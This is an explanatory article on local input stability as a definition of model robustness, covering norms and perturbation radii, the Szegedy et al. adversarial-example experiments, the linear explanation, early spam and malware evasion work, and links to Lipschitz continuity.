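# Local input stability as a definition of model robustness

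## What does it mean for a model to be stable under small input changes?

In machine learning, local input stability means that a model's output changes little, or not at all, for every input close to a given one. Many researchers define robustness this way. In *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, Albarghouthi (2021) describes this kind of robustness as the most-studied correctness property of neural networks. For example, altering a few pixels in a photograph of a person should not change the model's answer to "cupboard". Interest in the property grew after Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that image classifiers can fail on changes too small to see. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) lists sensor noise and uncleaned data among the causes of small changes that don't involve an attacker. In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with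 Constraints*, Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016) add a different camera lens, different lighting and the change from one video frame to the next.

"Robust" also has other meanings. Ghosh and Jana (2026), in *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences*, use it for training that withstands outliers and contaminated data, and other researchers use it for models that stay accurate when the data distribution shifts after training. Both differ from stability under small input changes, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) treats all three separately.

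### Models, outputs and scores

Here, a model is a function f that takes a list of numbers x and returns a number, a list of numbers or a label. For example, an image of a handwritten digit from the standard MNIST dataset is a list of 784 numbers, one for each pixel of a 28 by 28 grid, ranging from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Stability concerns only the finished function's inputs and outputs, not how it computes the outputs.

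In classification, the output is one label from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9. In regression, it is a quantity that can vary continuously. Steering an aircraft can be treated as either. Albarghouthi describes a collision-avoidance classifier that picks one of five commands (left, right, strong left, strong right, nothing). Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, trained a regression network to steer a simulated centimetre-scale drone modelled on a gliding seed. The network takes six numbers describing the drone's state and returns the distance to shift the drone's centre of mass.

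Most classifiers nonetheless have a continuous part, a score function that computes one number for each class. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score, so scores of 0.3 and 0.7 give the second class. The margin is the gap between the two highest scores. As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, the scores change gradually as the input changes, but the label jumps at the decision boundary, where the highest-scoring class changes.

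### How to measure a small change

Whether an input change counts as small depends on how the change is measured, usually with a norm, which turns the difference between two inputs into a single number. The ℓ2 norm gives the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared coordinate differences. The ℓ∞ norm gives the largest difference in any one coordinate. From the point (1, 2) to the point (2, 4), the coordinates differ by 1 and 2, so the ℓ2 distance is √5, about 2.24, and the ℓ∞ distance is 2.

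All the inputs within a distance ε of x form a ball around x, and ε is called the perturbation radius. In two dimensions, the ℓ2 ball is a disc, and the ℓ∞ ball is a square because each coordinate can change by up to ε regardless of the other.

The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms can rank two changes to an image in opposite orders. If every pixel of an MNIST image of a 7 changes by 0.1, the ℓ∞ distance is 0.1 and the ℓ2 distance is 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. If a single pixel instead goes from black to white, like a speck of dust, both distances are 1. The speck is therefore ten times as large as the uniform change under the ℓ∞ norm, but only about a third as large under the ℓ2 norm. Albarghouthi notes that an ℓ∞ ball wide enough to include the speck (ε = 1) also includes the all-black and all-white images, neither of which looks like a 7.

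A claim of stability means little without a norm and a radius. Bastani and colleagues wanted perturbations that would not change how a person reads the image, and in their experiments they used the ℓ∞ norm with a radius ε of 20 on the 0–255 pixel scale (about 0.08 on a 0–1 scale). Even a well-chosen norm only approximates similarity. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (2025) notes that two images or texts can be close in meaning even when their numerical encodings are far apart.

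### The two definitions

*Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (Einziger, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) defines stability for both classifiers and regression models (regressors), which makes the difference between the two definitions easy to see.

| | Classifier | Regressor |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the property | ε-robust at x | (ε, δ)-robust at x |
| Condition | for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, f(x′) = f(x) | for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ |
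| Numbers to choose | ε | ε and δ |

(Einziger and colleagues write "< ε" for the input where Brau and colleagues write "≤ ε". The difference affects only inputs at a distance of exactly ε, and the table follows the second convention.)

The definition of stability for a regressor has a parameter that the classifier's definition does not, the output tolerance δ, which is the largest output change that still counts as small. Without δ, the definition would be nearly useless, because the output would have to stay exactly the same throughout the ball, and only a constant function does that around every input. For example, if f(x) = 3x, an input change of up to 0.05 changes the output by up to 0.15, so f is stable with δ = 0.2 but unstable with δ = 0.1. The tolerance is in the units of the output, such as metres, degrees or euros, and somebody who knows the application has to choose it.

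*Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* uses a general condition with a distance measure and a tolerance for both inputs and outputs. If two labels are at distance 0 when they are the same and distance 1 when they differ, any output tolerance δ below 1 gives the classifier definition, which requires the label to stay the same. The exact value of δ therefore doesn't matter for classifiers, which may be part of why research has favoured them. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) describes proofs of robustness as well established for classification and the robustness of regression models as less explored.

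### A classifier with one input

Consider a classifier that takes one number between 0 and 1 and returns "high" if the number is at least 0.5 and "low" otherwise. Set ε = 0.05.

At x = 0.80, the ball is the interval from 0.75 to 0.85. The classifier labels every number in this interval "high", so it is stable at 0.80. At x = 0.52, the ball is the interval from 0.47 to 0.57, which includes numbers the classifier labels "low", such as 0.49. So the classifier is unstable at 0.52, even though its label for 0.52 may be correct.

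The scores give the same result. Let the score for "high" be x and the score for "low" be 1 − x. The margin between them is 0.60 at x = 0.80 and 0.04 at x = 0.52. A step of 0.05 towards the threshold lowers one score by 0.05 and raises the other by 0.05. This reduces the margin by 0.10, which is far less than 0.60 but more than 0.04, so the prediction changes only at x = 0.52. This reasoning depends on how fast the scores can change, which the Lipschitz constant of the score function measures.

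One can also measure stability without fixing ε, by finding the distance from an input to the nearest input with a different label. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this distance the local robust radius. An input is stable if its radius exceeds ε. The radius is 0.30 at x = 0.80 and 0.02 at x = 0.52.

Every input from 0.45 up to 0.55 is unstable in this example, and moving the threshold only moves the band. Any classifier that uses both labels on an unbroken range of inputs has a boundary with unstable inputs on either side, so it is unreasonable to demand stability at every possible input. Stability should instead be judged by how many of the inputs that occur in practice fall inside the band.

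### One input and a whole data set

Both definitions in the table concern a single input x. In *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) call this a local property, as opposed to global robustness over a population of inputs. Einziger and colleagues concede that stability at one input is little evidence about the model as a whole. They extend both definitions to a data set by calling a model robust to degree ρ if it is stable for at least a share ρ of the inputs.

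Bastani and colleagues use two measures. Adversarial frequency is the share of inputs whose distance to the nearest differently labelled input is ε or less. Adversarial severity is the average distance for those inputs. Suppose the threshold classifier is given five inputs: 0.10, 0.46, 0.52, 0.80 and 0.95. It is unstable at 0.46 and 0.52, which lie 0.04 and 0.02 from the threshold, so the frequency is 2 in 5 and the severity is 0.03. A smaller severity is worse because a smaller change is enough to alter the label. Bastani and colleagues consider frequency more important in most cases and use severity to distinguish between models with similar frequencies.

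A stability score depends on the model, the data set, the norm and the radius. The same classifier would score 5 out of 5 on inputs that all lay near 0 or 1.

### The worst change and the average change

Both definitions set a condition that must hold for every x′ in the ball, so a single point that violates it makes the model non-robust at that input, however unlikely that point is. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) objects that this discards information. If a model classifies 99% of the ball around input A correctly but only 1% of the ball around input B, both inputs count as non-robust, even though random noise will almost never cause an error at A and will nearly always cause one at B.

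Their alternative, average-case robustness, is the probability that the predicted class stays the same when random noise is added to the input. In the one-dimensional example, if the noise is spread evenly over the interval, the class stays the same 70% of the time at 0.52 and 90% of the time at 0.46, though both inputs fail the worst-case test. Estimating this probability by sampling is slow. Han and colleagues needed around 10,000 noisy copies of each image before the estimate settled for the image classifiers they tried, and most of their paper is about finding a faster formula.

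The worst-case and typical effects of a small input change differ only modestly in one dimension, but they differ greatly with hundreds of inputs. Take a score that is a weighted sum of 784 pixels, where each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and let each pixel change by up to 0.1. An adversary who knows the weights can change every pixel so that all the shifts in the score go the same way. Each shift is only 0.001, but together they add up to 0.784. If coin flips choose the directions instead, most of the shifts cancel, and the typical total is about 0.001 × √784 = 0.028, so the worst change is 28 times the typical one. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives the general rule that the largest possible shift in such a score within an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. This fits Brau and colleagues' claim that adversarial perturbations in general take fairly little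 computation to find, yet rarely arise by chance unless they are large.

Which view is better depends on the purpose. Han and colleagues connect the worst case with security and recommend the average for understanding and debugging a model. The worst case is also much harder to check, because no finite number of trials can cover a whole ball. Bastani and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when they retrained a digit classifier on adversarial examples (inputs changed slightly and deliberately so that the model errs on them) found by one search algorithm. The new network appeared more robust than the old one when measured with that same algorithm, but not when measured with a second, more accurate one.

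For continuous outputs, stability can also be defined in the average case. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, add random noise to a network's inputs and estimate a likely upper bound on its mean squared error, the average squared difference between the predicted and correct outputs. Their measure therefore reflects both the network's error without noise and how much the noise changes its outputs.

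### Stable and correct

Both definitions in the table compare the model's output at x′ with its own output at x, not with the correct answer, so a model can be stable and wrong. In the extreme case, a classifier that returns "low" for every input is useless but stable at every input and every radius.

Researchers usually deal with this by counting only the inputs on which a classifier is both correct and stable. Brau and colleagues call that share robust accuracy. At radius 0 it equals ordinary accuracy, because every classifier is stable when the input doesn't change. Suppose the threshold classifier labels all five earlier inputs correctly except 0.80, whose true label is "low". With ε = 0.05, it is stable on three inputs (0.10, 0.80 and 0.95) but both correct and stable on only two. The classifier that always returns "low" is correct and stable on three, so it scores higher even though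 it ignores its input. With ε = 0, the threshold classifier scores higher, by four to three. This example proves nothing about real data sets, but it shows that the choice of radius can decide which of two models looks better.

Papers define "robust" differently. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) calls a classifier "stable" if its prediction does not change and "robust" only if the prediction is also correct. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (2020) calls a classifier "robust" if its prediction does not change and "astute" if the prediction is also correct. A classifier whose prediction is wrong but does not change is therefore robust under the 2020 definition but not under the 2023 one.

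The distinction between stability and robust accuracy matters most once a model is in use. A certificate is a proven radius around an input within which the output stays the same or within tolerance, and a program can compute one for a new input without knowing the right answer. Measuring robust accuracy requires the right answers, which are available for a test set but not for a new input. If the model is "confidently wrong" at that input, as Brau and colleagues put it, the certificate guarantees only that the model stays wrong within the radius.

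## What did Szegedy and colleagues find, and did the idea begin with them?

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that they could make accurate image classifiers err by changing images so slightly that a person would hardly notice. They called the changed images adversarial examples. Some authors date the discovery to 2014 because Szegedy and colleagues presented the work at the International Conference on Learning Representations that year.

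### Searching for the smallest change

Szegedy and colleagues took an image x, chose a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r that would make the classifier f return l:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

Here m is the number of pixel values, and the last condition keeps each one between 0 and 1 so that the result is a valid image. The size of the smallest r that meets the conditions is the distance from x to the nearest image with the label l. The shortest such distance over all the wrong labels is the local robust radius.

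This problem is hard to solve exactly, so Szegedy and colleagues solved an easier one. They minimised c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l), where the loss is a continuous number that falls as the network gets closer to returning l. The constant c sets how much weight the size of the change to the image receives. If c is too high, the image barely changes and keeps its label, while if c is too low, the label changes but the image changes more than it needs to. They therefore searched for a value of c at which the change was just large enough to change the label.

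The answer is approximate, because a neural network's loss can have many local minima and the search may stop at one that isn't the lowest. But the changed image does get the wrong label, so the true smallest change may be smaller than r but can't be larger.

### Results on photographs and digits

Szegedy and colleagues measured the size of a change by its distortion, the square root of the average squared change per pixel. For AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest, the average distortion over 64 photographs was 0.0065, less than two steps on the usual 0–255 pixel scale. In the examples they printed, AlexNet labelled every changed photograph "ostrich". They also attacked a car detector built on a network with about a billion parameters. They report finding a very close adversarial example for every image they tried, on every network.

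Szegedy and colleagues give their most detailed numbers for six classifiers of MNIST digits. The "linear" classifiers have no hidden layers, and the weight penalty is a term in the training loss that keeps the weights small.

| Classifier | Error on test images | Average distortion that reduced accuracy to 0% | Error under random noise of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak weight penalty | 7.4% | 0.062 | 5.0% |
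| Linear, medium weight penalty | 9.4% | 0.10 | 10.1% |
| Linear, strong weight penalty | 20% | 0.14 | 18.3% |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 | 0% |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 | 0% |
| Autoencoder with 400 units | 1.9% | 0.086 | 0.8% |

(The last two columns refer to training images. The noise is Gaussian, and 0.1 is its standard deviation.)

The network with two layers of 100 units misclassified only 1.64% of the test images, but a distortion of 0.058 was enough to make it misclassify every training image. This distortion is an ℓ2 distance of about 1.6 (0.058 × √784), which is more than changing one pixel from black to white (a distance of 1) but less than changing every pixel by 0.1 (a distance of 2.8).

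Random noise did far less damage. Noise of 0.1 caused this network no errors, and noise of 0.3, about five times the adversarial distortion, caused errors on 5% of the images. Szegedy and colleagues also show digits that are hardly readable under noise with a standard deviation of 1. Accuracy on those was still 51%, although they don't state which classifier they used. So the network's weakness was specific to changes computed for it, which explains why ordinary testing had not revealed it.

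With a weak weight penalty, a linear classifier in the table failed at a distortion of 0.062, about the same as the networks with hidden layers, so the problem does not require depth. A strong penalty more than doubled the distortion needed to make the classifier fail, but it also raised the test error to 20%.

Szegedy and colleagues also tried adding adversarial examples to the training data, an early version of a defence that others later developed much further. The test error of a network with two layers of 100 units fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for the weight penalty alone and about 1.3% for dropout, a standard method that switches off random units during training. The experiment measured these errors on ordinary images and didn't test whether the network had become more stable.

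### Changes that also work on other networks

An adversarial example might exploit a quirk of one training run. To test this, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images in half and trained three networks. They trained networks A and B on the same half but gave them different layer sizes. They trained network C on the other half, with the same layer sizes as A. They then altered the test images to fool A and tested B and C on the altered images.

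| Test images | Error of network B | Error of network C |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Changed to fool A, distortion 0.062 | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Same changes amplified to 0.1 | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of 0.1 | 2.8% | 2.7% |

At their original size, the changes hardly transferred to C, which made errors on 5.9% of the changed images, compared with 2.1% of the unchanged ones. When the changes were amplified, C made errors on 43% of the images, about 16 times as many as with random noise of the same size. The error rate varied with the pair of networks. For example, amplified changes computed for C caused A to make errors on 27% of the images and B on 50%.

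The smallest change that fools one network is usually too small to fool a second, but a larger change in the same direction often works. This was the paper's most surprising result, because the two networks had no training images in common. It also means that an attacker doesn't need access to the network under attack.

### Why a classifier should be stable

Szegedy and colleagues' reason for expecting stability is that a "small perturbation cannot change the object category of an image". This premise is about images and their categories rather than neural networks, and it is why a changed label counts as an error. If the first label was correct and the object is still the same, the new label must be wrong. Without the premise, a changed label shows only that the classifier responded to a change in its input, which may be what it should do. For example, a classifier that reports whether a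 bank account is overdrawn should change its answer when the balance falls from 0.00 to −0.01.

Later in the paper, they state the premise more cautiously, writing that tiny changes do not "normally" alter the class of an image and that the assumption is "typically valid for computer vision problems". They do not claim this for other kinds of input, or for continuous outputs, where the premise fails for reasons given in a later section.

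The paper doesn't give a general definition of robustness. It comes closest in describing an assumption that Szegedy and colleagues find implicit in earlier arguments about deep learning, that the network gives the correct class a high probability everywhere within some small enough radius ε of a training image x. This differs from local input stability in two ways. It refers to the correct class, whereas stability compares the model's output with its output at x. It also leaves ε open, which makes it too easy to satisfy. If a network's scores are continuous and the correct class has a high probability at x, it also has a high probability at every point close enough to x, though the radius might be only a billionth of a grey level. The assumption can fail only if someone fixes ε beforehand, for example at the smallest change a person can see, which is the scale the experiments address.

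Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, came closer to a definition by giving a reason for a particular ε. Digital images often store each pixel in 8 bits, which discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range. A classifier has no good reason to respond if no pixel changes by more than the camera or file format would discard. They add that the classes must be well separated, a condition the overdrawn account doesn't meet.

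### Discontinuous or merely steep?

In the abstract of their 2013 paper, Szegedy and colleagues describe the functions that networks learn as "fairly discontinuous". Taken literally, this is wrong. Brau and colleagues point out that every feed-forward network built from standard layers (they exclude attention layers) has a finite Lipschitz constant, so its scores are continuous. Szegedy and colleagues also compute an upper bound on how much each layer of AlexNet can magnify a change, and a function with such a bound can't jump. The predicted label does jump at the decision boundary, but that is true of any classifier that predicts more than one label.

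The experiments show that the scores are steep. A steep function can look like a step even if it is continuous. For example, the continuous function 1/(1 + e^(−1000(x − 0.5))) rises from 0.007 at x = 0.495 to 0.993 at x = 0.505, so anyone who sampled it at intervals of 0.01 would take it for a step. The difference between a steep function and a step matters because researchers can measure steepness, limit it and compare it between models.

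Szegedy and colleagues also suggest that adversarial examples might be like the rational numbers, extremely rare but found near virtually every test image. The comparison can't be literally true either, because a network's scores vary continuously with its input. If a wrong class has the highest score at some point, without a tie, it also has the highest score throughout a small ball around that point. Adversarial examples therefore fill regions with volume, whereas the rational numbers don't fill any interval.

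### The linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues rejected the comparison with rational numbers for a different reason. They argued that isolated pockets of error could not explain why the same images fool several networks. They also proposed that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are too linear, contrary to the common view that the networks' extreme nonlinearity is the cause.

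Their argument starts with a score that is a weighted sum of the inputs, w·x. As in the earlier example with 784 pixels, the score shifts most when every coordinate changes by the full ε in the harmful direction. The shift is then

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁, the ℓ1 norm of the weights, is the sum of their absolute values. If the average absolute weight is m, the shift is εmn. It therefore grows with the number of inputs n, even though no single input changes by more than ε. With m = 0.01 and ε = 0.007, the score of an MNIST image with 784 inputs can shift by only 0.055. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, and its score can shift by 10.5.

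Whether a shift of 10.5 matters depends on its size relative to the score of the unchanged image, which also grows with n. In their textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, Petersen and Zech (2025) give a change that always flips the label of a linear classifier with its threshold at 0. It alters no coordinate by more than 2|w·x|/‖w‖₁, and anything above half of that is enough. If the weights match the image only loosely, most terms of w·x cancel and the score grows roughly with √n, while ‖w‖₁ grows with n, so the change needed per coordinate shrinks as the number of inputs grows. If the weights match the image closely, little cancels and the change needed shrinks much less, so high dimension makes adversarial examples likely but doesn't guarantee them.

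For a linear classifier, this follows from arithmetic. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they changed each pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction. For deep networks, the explanation is a hypothesis. These networks are not linear overall, but their designers choose components that behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train. In a network built from ReLU units, which either pass a number on or replace it with zero, the score is exactly linear within each of many regions. Petersen and Zech show that such a network has an adversarial example if the region around the image is large enough to contain the required change and that change doesn't alter the true class.

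To test the hypothesis, Goodfellow and colleagues treated deep networks as if they were linear. Their fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the loss once and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss. If the networks were strongly curved near the images, such a crude step should often fail. With ε = 0.25, it made a deep network misclassify 89.4% of the MNIST test images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. The changes are visible. If every pixel moves by 0.25, the ℓ2 distance is 7, more than four times the 1.6 in the 2013 experiment. Goodfellow and colleagues defend this ε on the grounds that people can still read the digits easily, which again relies on the premise that the category stays the same.

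The linear explanation also accounts for transfer. If a change causes errors because of its direction rather than the exact point it leads to, and networks trained on the same task learn similar weights, then a direction that causes errors in one network should cause them in the others. This fits the 2013 finding that amplified changes transferred much better. Goodfellow and colleagues also tested the prediction that a linear classifier should make the same mistakes as a deep network. When both misclassified an adversarial example made for the deep network, the linear classifier chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. An RBF network, which is confident only near particular points and is much less linear, did so 54.3% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues accept that their hypothesis doesn't explain every shared mistake.

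### Spam filters and malware detectors

Attacks on classifiers are older than the term "adversarial example". Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, object to histories that begin in 2014. They date the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed how to get spam past a linear filter. A spammer would misspell words that the filter associated with spam or add words typical of legitimate email, starting with the words that had the largest weights. Biggio has an interest in the earlier date because he led one of the neglected studies, but a 2020 survey, *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, gives the same date and criticizes the many papers on deep networks that seem to overlook the earlier work.

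The arithmetic of the linear explanation also applies to the spam attacks, but with a different measure of the size of a change. A spammer wants to alter few words and doesn't mind altering each one completely. If the limit is on the total change rather than on each coordinate, the largest possible shift in the filter's score is that limit times the largest single weight. Before 2010, researchers therefore suggested training filters with more even weights, so that a spammer would have to alter more words. This wouldn't help against an attack that changes every pixel slightly, because evening out the weights lowers the largest one but not necessarily their sum.

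Some researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be safer. Biggio and Roli recount that in 2013 Šrndić and Laskov attacked their own nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files and got only 0.025% of the malicious files past it. The attack was too weak because it suited linear classifiers, but Šrndić and Laskov suspected that the nonlinearity had protected the detector.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, supplied a stronger one, in the same year as the paper by Szegedy and colleagues and independently of it. Their classifier computes a number g(x) and calls a file malicious if g(x) is 0 or more. The attacker solves

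minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

where x⁰ is the original malicious file, d is a distance and d_max is the most that the attacker can change. They solved this by following the gradient of g, which works for nonlinear classifiers as well. Szegedy and colleagues fixed the wrong label and minimised the distance. Biggio and colleagues fixed the distance and looked for the most confident error within it, because an attack that only just crosses the boundary would fail if the defender moved the threshold slightly. Their version is closer to the definition of local input stability, which also fixes a radius and asks about the worst point inside it.

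In the main experiment, the inputs were counts of about 100 keywords in PDF files, and the attacker could add keywords but not remove any. Adding 5 to 10 keywords got almost every malicious file past a linear support vector machine, a classifier trained to leave a wide margin between two classes. Biggio and colleagues also found a form of transfer, because the attack was almost as successful when the attacker couldn't see the detector and had to practise on a substitute trained on 100 other files.

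Biggio and colleagues also attacked digits, turning a 3 into an image that the classifier took for a 7, although it looked little like one. Biggio and Roli later described this as the first adversarial example on MNIST against a nonlinear method, but according to the 2013 paper, the classifier was a linear support vector machine. Biggio and colleagues used distance to represent the attacker's effort and didn't aim for changes that nobody could see. A malicious file stayed malicious because the attacker only added to it, so they didn't need to assume that small changes preserve the category.

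### Older mathematics of small changes

The idea that classifiers should be stable, as distinct from the discovery that they are not, also appeared in print before 2013. In *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) write that a good image classifier should give the same answer when the image is altered a little. This is one of several motivations they give for robust optimization, which means choosing the model that does best under the worst disturbance of its data.

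The usual way of training a support vector machine minimises the total error on the training data plus a penalty λ‖w‖ on the weights. Their main result is a proof that this is the same as minimising the total error without the penalty while an adversary moves the training inputs, where λ limits the combined size of all the movements. The proof assumes that no linear classifier separates the training data perfectly. Moving an input by δ shifts its score by w·δ, so the adversary can add at most λ‖w‖ to the total error. If the movements are measured in the ℓ∞ norm, ‖w‖ is the ℓ1 norm from the linear explanation. A penalty used to prevent overfitting had therefore also been protecting against small input changes.

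Similar results for regression are older still. *Gaussian Robust Classification* (2011) traces the first ones to El Ghaoui and Lebret in 1997 and to Bishop's work in the 1990s. The survey *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) describes two standard forms of regression as solutions to a problem in which an adversary disturbs the data. These are Tikhonov regularization, which penalises the squares of the weights, and the lasso, which penalises their absolute values.

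Neural network researchers had already penalised sensitivity directly. In the early 1990s, Drucker and LeCun added a training penalty on the gradient of the network's error with respect to its inputs. In 2011, Rifai and colleagues used a similar penalty in the contractive autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input into a short code that stays steady when the input changes slightly. These penalties reduce the slope at the training points, but they don't guarantee how the network behaves at the worst point within a given radius. Their inventors wanted better generalisation or more useful features, not protection from an attacker.

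The oldest related idea comes from numerical analysis, where the condition number measures how much a problem magnifies a relative error in its input. Subtracting 1 from 1.001 gives 0.001. If the 1.001 is too high by 0.1%, the result roughly doubles, so the condition number is about 1,000. Numerical analysts call such a problem ill-conditioned and reserve "unstable" for a method of calculation that adds avoidable errors. The distinction is useful here because a sensitive output is a fault in the method only if the problem itself is not sensitive. For photographs of objects, the premise about categories implies that the problem is not sensitive.

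Xu and colleagues note that "stability" had yet another meaning in machine learning. A learning algorithm is stable in this sense if removing one training example barely changes the function it learns. The change is to the training data rather than to the input of a finished model.

### What the 2013 paper deserves credit for

Petersen and Zech credit Szegedy and colleagues with first documenting the effect in image classification. This is fair if "the effect" means that accurate deep networks misclassify images after changes a person can hardly see. Biggio and colleagues had fooled a digit classifier in the same year, but their classifier was simpler and they did not try to hide the change. Szegedy and colleagues' 2013 paper introduced the name "adversarial example" and gave evidence that the changes can transfer between networks with different layer sizes trained on separate data. Biggio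 and Roli attribute the enormous interest that followed to the discovery that the changes were almost imperceptible.

Szegedy and colleagues don't get credit for attacking classifiers by optimization, which Biggio and colleagues did independently, or for the idea that an image classifier should ignore slight changes, which Xu and colleagues had stated five years earlier. They also don't get credit for the definition of robustness. Researchers who cite the 2013 paper for "a model is robust if small input changes produce only small output changes" are citing an experiment on image classifiers and a premise about object categories. A better reference for the definition is a later paper that states it with a norm, a radius and an output tolerance, such as the one by Einziger and colleagues.

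## How is stability related to Lipschitz continuity?

The 2013 experiments showed that a classifier's scores can be steep, and the Lipschitz constant is the usual measure of how steep a function gets. For a function f, it is the smallest number L such that

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′

In words, the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. For f(x) = 3x, L is 3. The function f(x) = x² has no Lipschitz constant on the whole number line, because it keeps getting steeper, but on the interval from 0 to 1 its constant is 2. Functions that have a Lipschitz constant are called Lipschitz continuous, after the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz. According to Brau and colleagues, he first published a version of the inequality in 1864, in a study of Fourier series.

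The constant is global if the inequality holds for every pair of inputs, and local if it holds only for pairs within some region, such as a ball around one input. A local constant can be far smaller than the global one. The steep function 1/(1 + e^(−1000(x − 0.5))) from the previous section has a global constant of 250, which is its slope at x = 0.5, but its local constant on the interval from 0.75 to 0.85 is below 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

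### Slopes and gradients

For a smooth function of one number, L is the steepest slope. If the function has several inputs and one output, L is the greatest length of its gradient. If it also has several outputs, the gradient becomes a matrix of slopes, the Jacobian, and L is the largest operator norm of that matrix in the region, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Networks built from ReLU units have kinks where the slope is undefined, but L can still be defined by the slopes elsewhere. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) cites Rademacher's theorem that a Lipschitz function has a gradient almost everywhere and that the largest of those gradients gives L.

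The value of L depends on the norm used to measure the input change. For changes measured in ℓ2, L is computed from the gradient's ℓ2 norm, and for changes measured in ℓ∞, from its ℓ1 norm. For the weighted sum of 784 pixels with weights of 0.01 or −0.01, L is therefore 0.28 under ℓ2 and 7.84 under ℓ∞. Multiplying 7.84 by a change of 0.1 per pixel gives 0.784, the same worst-case shift as before.

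### A Lipschitz constant implies stability

Suppose f has the Lipschitz constant L on the ball of radius ε around x. Then for every x′ in the ball,

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ L‖x′ − x‖ ≤ Lε

so f is (ε, Lε)-robust at x, in the notation of Einziger and colleagues. It follows that for an output tolerance δ, every input change of size δ/L or less is safe. For example, f(x) = 3x with a tolerance of 0.2 has a safe radius of 0.2/3, about 0.067. If L is a local constant, the safe radius also can't exceed the radius of the ball on which L holds.

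The proof only compares x′ with x, so it needs a weaker condition than Lipschitz continuity. Lassance, Gripon and colleagues (2019) use this weaker condition to define robustness in *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures*. They call a network α-robust if its output changes by at most α times the input change, for every change below a chosen radius and every starting point in a chosen set, such as the training data. One of their examples is the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−x)) with starting points −10 and 10. For small radii, α is almost 0. It rises sharply near a radius of 10, where the changed input can reach the boundary between the classes at 0. Even then, α never exceeds about 0.074, although the sigmoid's Lipschitz constant is 0.25, because the sigmoid is nearly flat for most of the distance between each starting point and the steep part around 0.

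### Stability doesn't imply a small Lipschitz constant

The converse is false, because a stable function can have a large Lipschitz constant or none. The function f(x) = 0.01·sin(1,000,000x) stays between −0.01 and 0.01, so its output never changes by more than 0.02, however far the input moves. With a tolerance of 0.02, it is stable at every input and every radius. But its slope reaches 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000, so the formula δ/L guarantees a radius of only 0.000002. A function that jumps from 0 to 0.01 at a single point is also stable at every input and radius with this tolerance, but it has no Lipschitz constant.

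Stability with a fixed ε and δ limits only the total change within the ball, while the Lipschitz inequality applies at every scale, including to fluctuations too small to matter. Requiring stability at every scale makes the two conditions equivalent, since a function has a Lipschitz constant of at most L exactly when it is (ε, Lε)-robust at every input for every ε. The Lipschitz inequality for any two points follows from setting ε to the distance between them. For one chosen ε and δ, a small enough L guarantees stability but is not required, so a model with a very large L may still be stable enough for its purpose.

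### Why labels can't be Lipschitz but scores can

As before, the distance between two different labels is 1. Suppose a classifier gives different labels to two inputs a distance d apart, and every point on the line between them is a valid input. Divide the line into n equal steps. The label must change on at least one step, where the output changes by 1 and the input by d/n. Their ratio, n/d, grows without limit as n increases, so no Lipschitz constant L is large enough. Brau and colleagues argue more briefly that every Lipschitz function is continuous, and a classifier that uses more than one label is not.

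This argument needs a connected set of inputs. Images with 8 bits per pixel value form a grid of separate points, and on a 0–1 scale any two different images are at least 1/255 apart. Every classifier on that grid therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 255, so this bound can't distinguish a good classifier from a bad one.

A classifier can have a local Lipschitz constant even if it has no global one. Lassance and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates the points 0 and 1 with a threshold halfway between them. Its slope is infinite at the threshold, so it has no global constant. But its label doesn't change within any radius smaller than 0.5 around either point, so the local constant there is 0.

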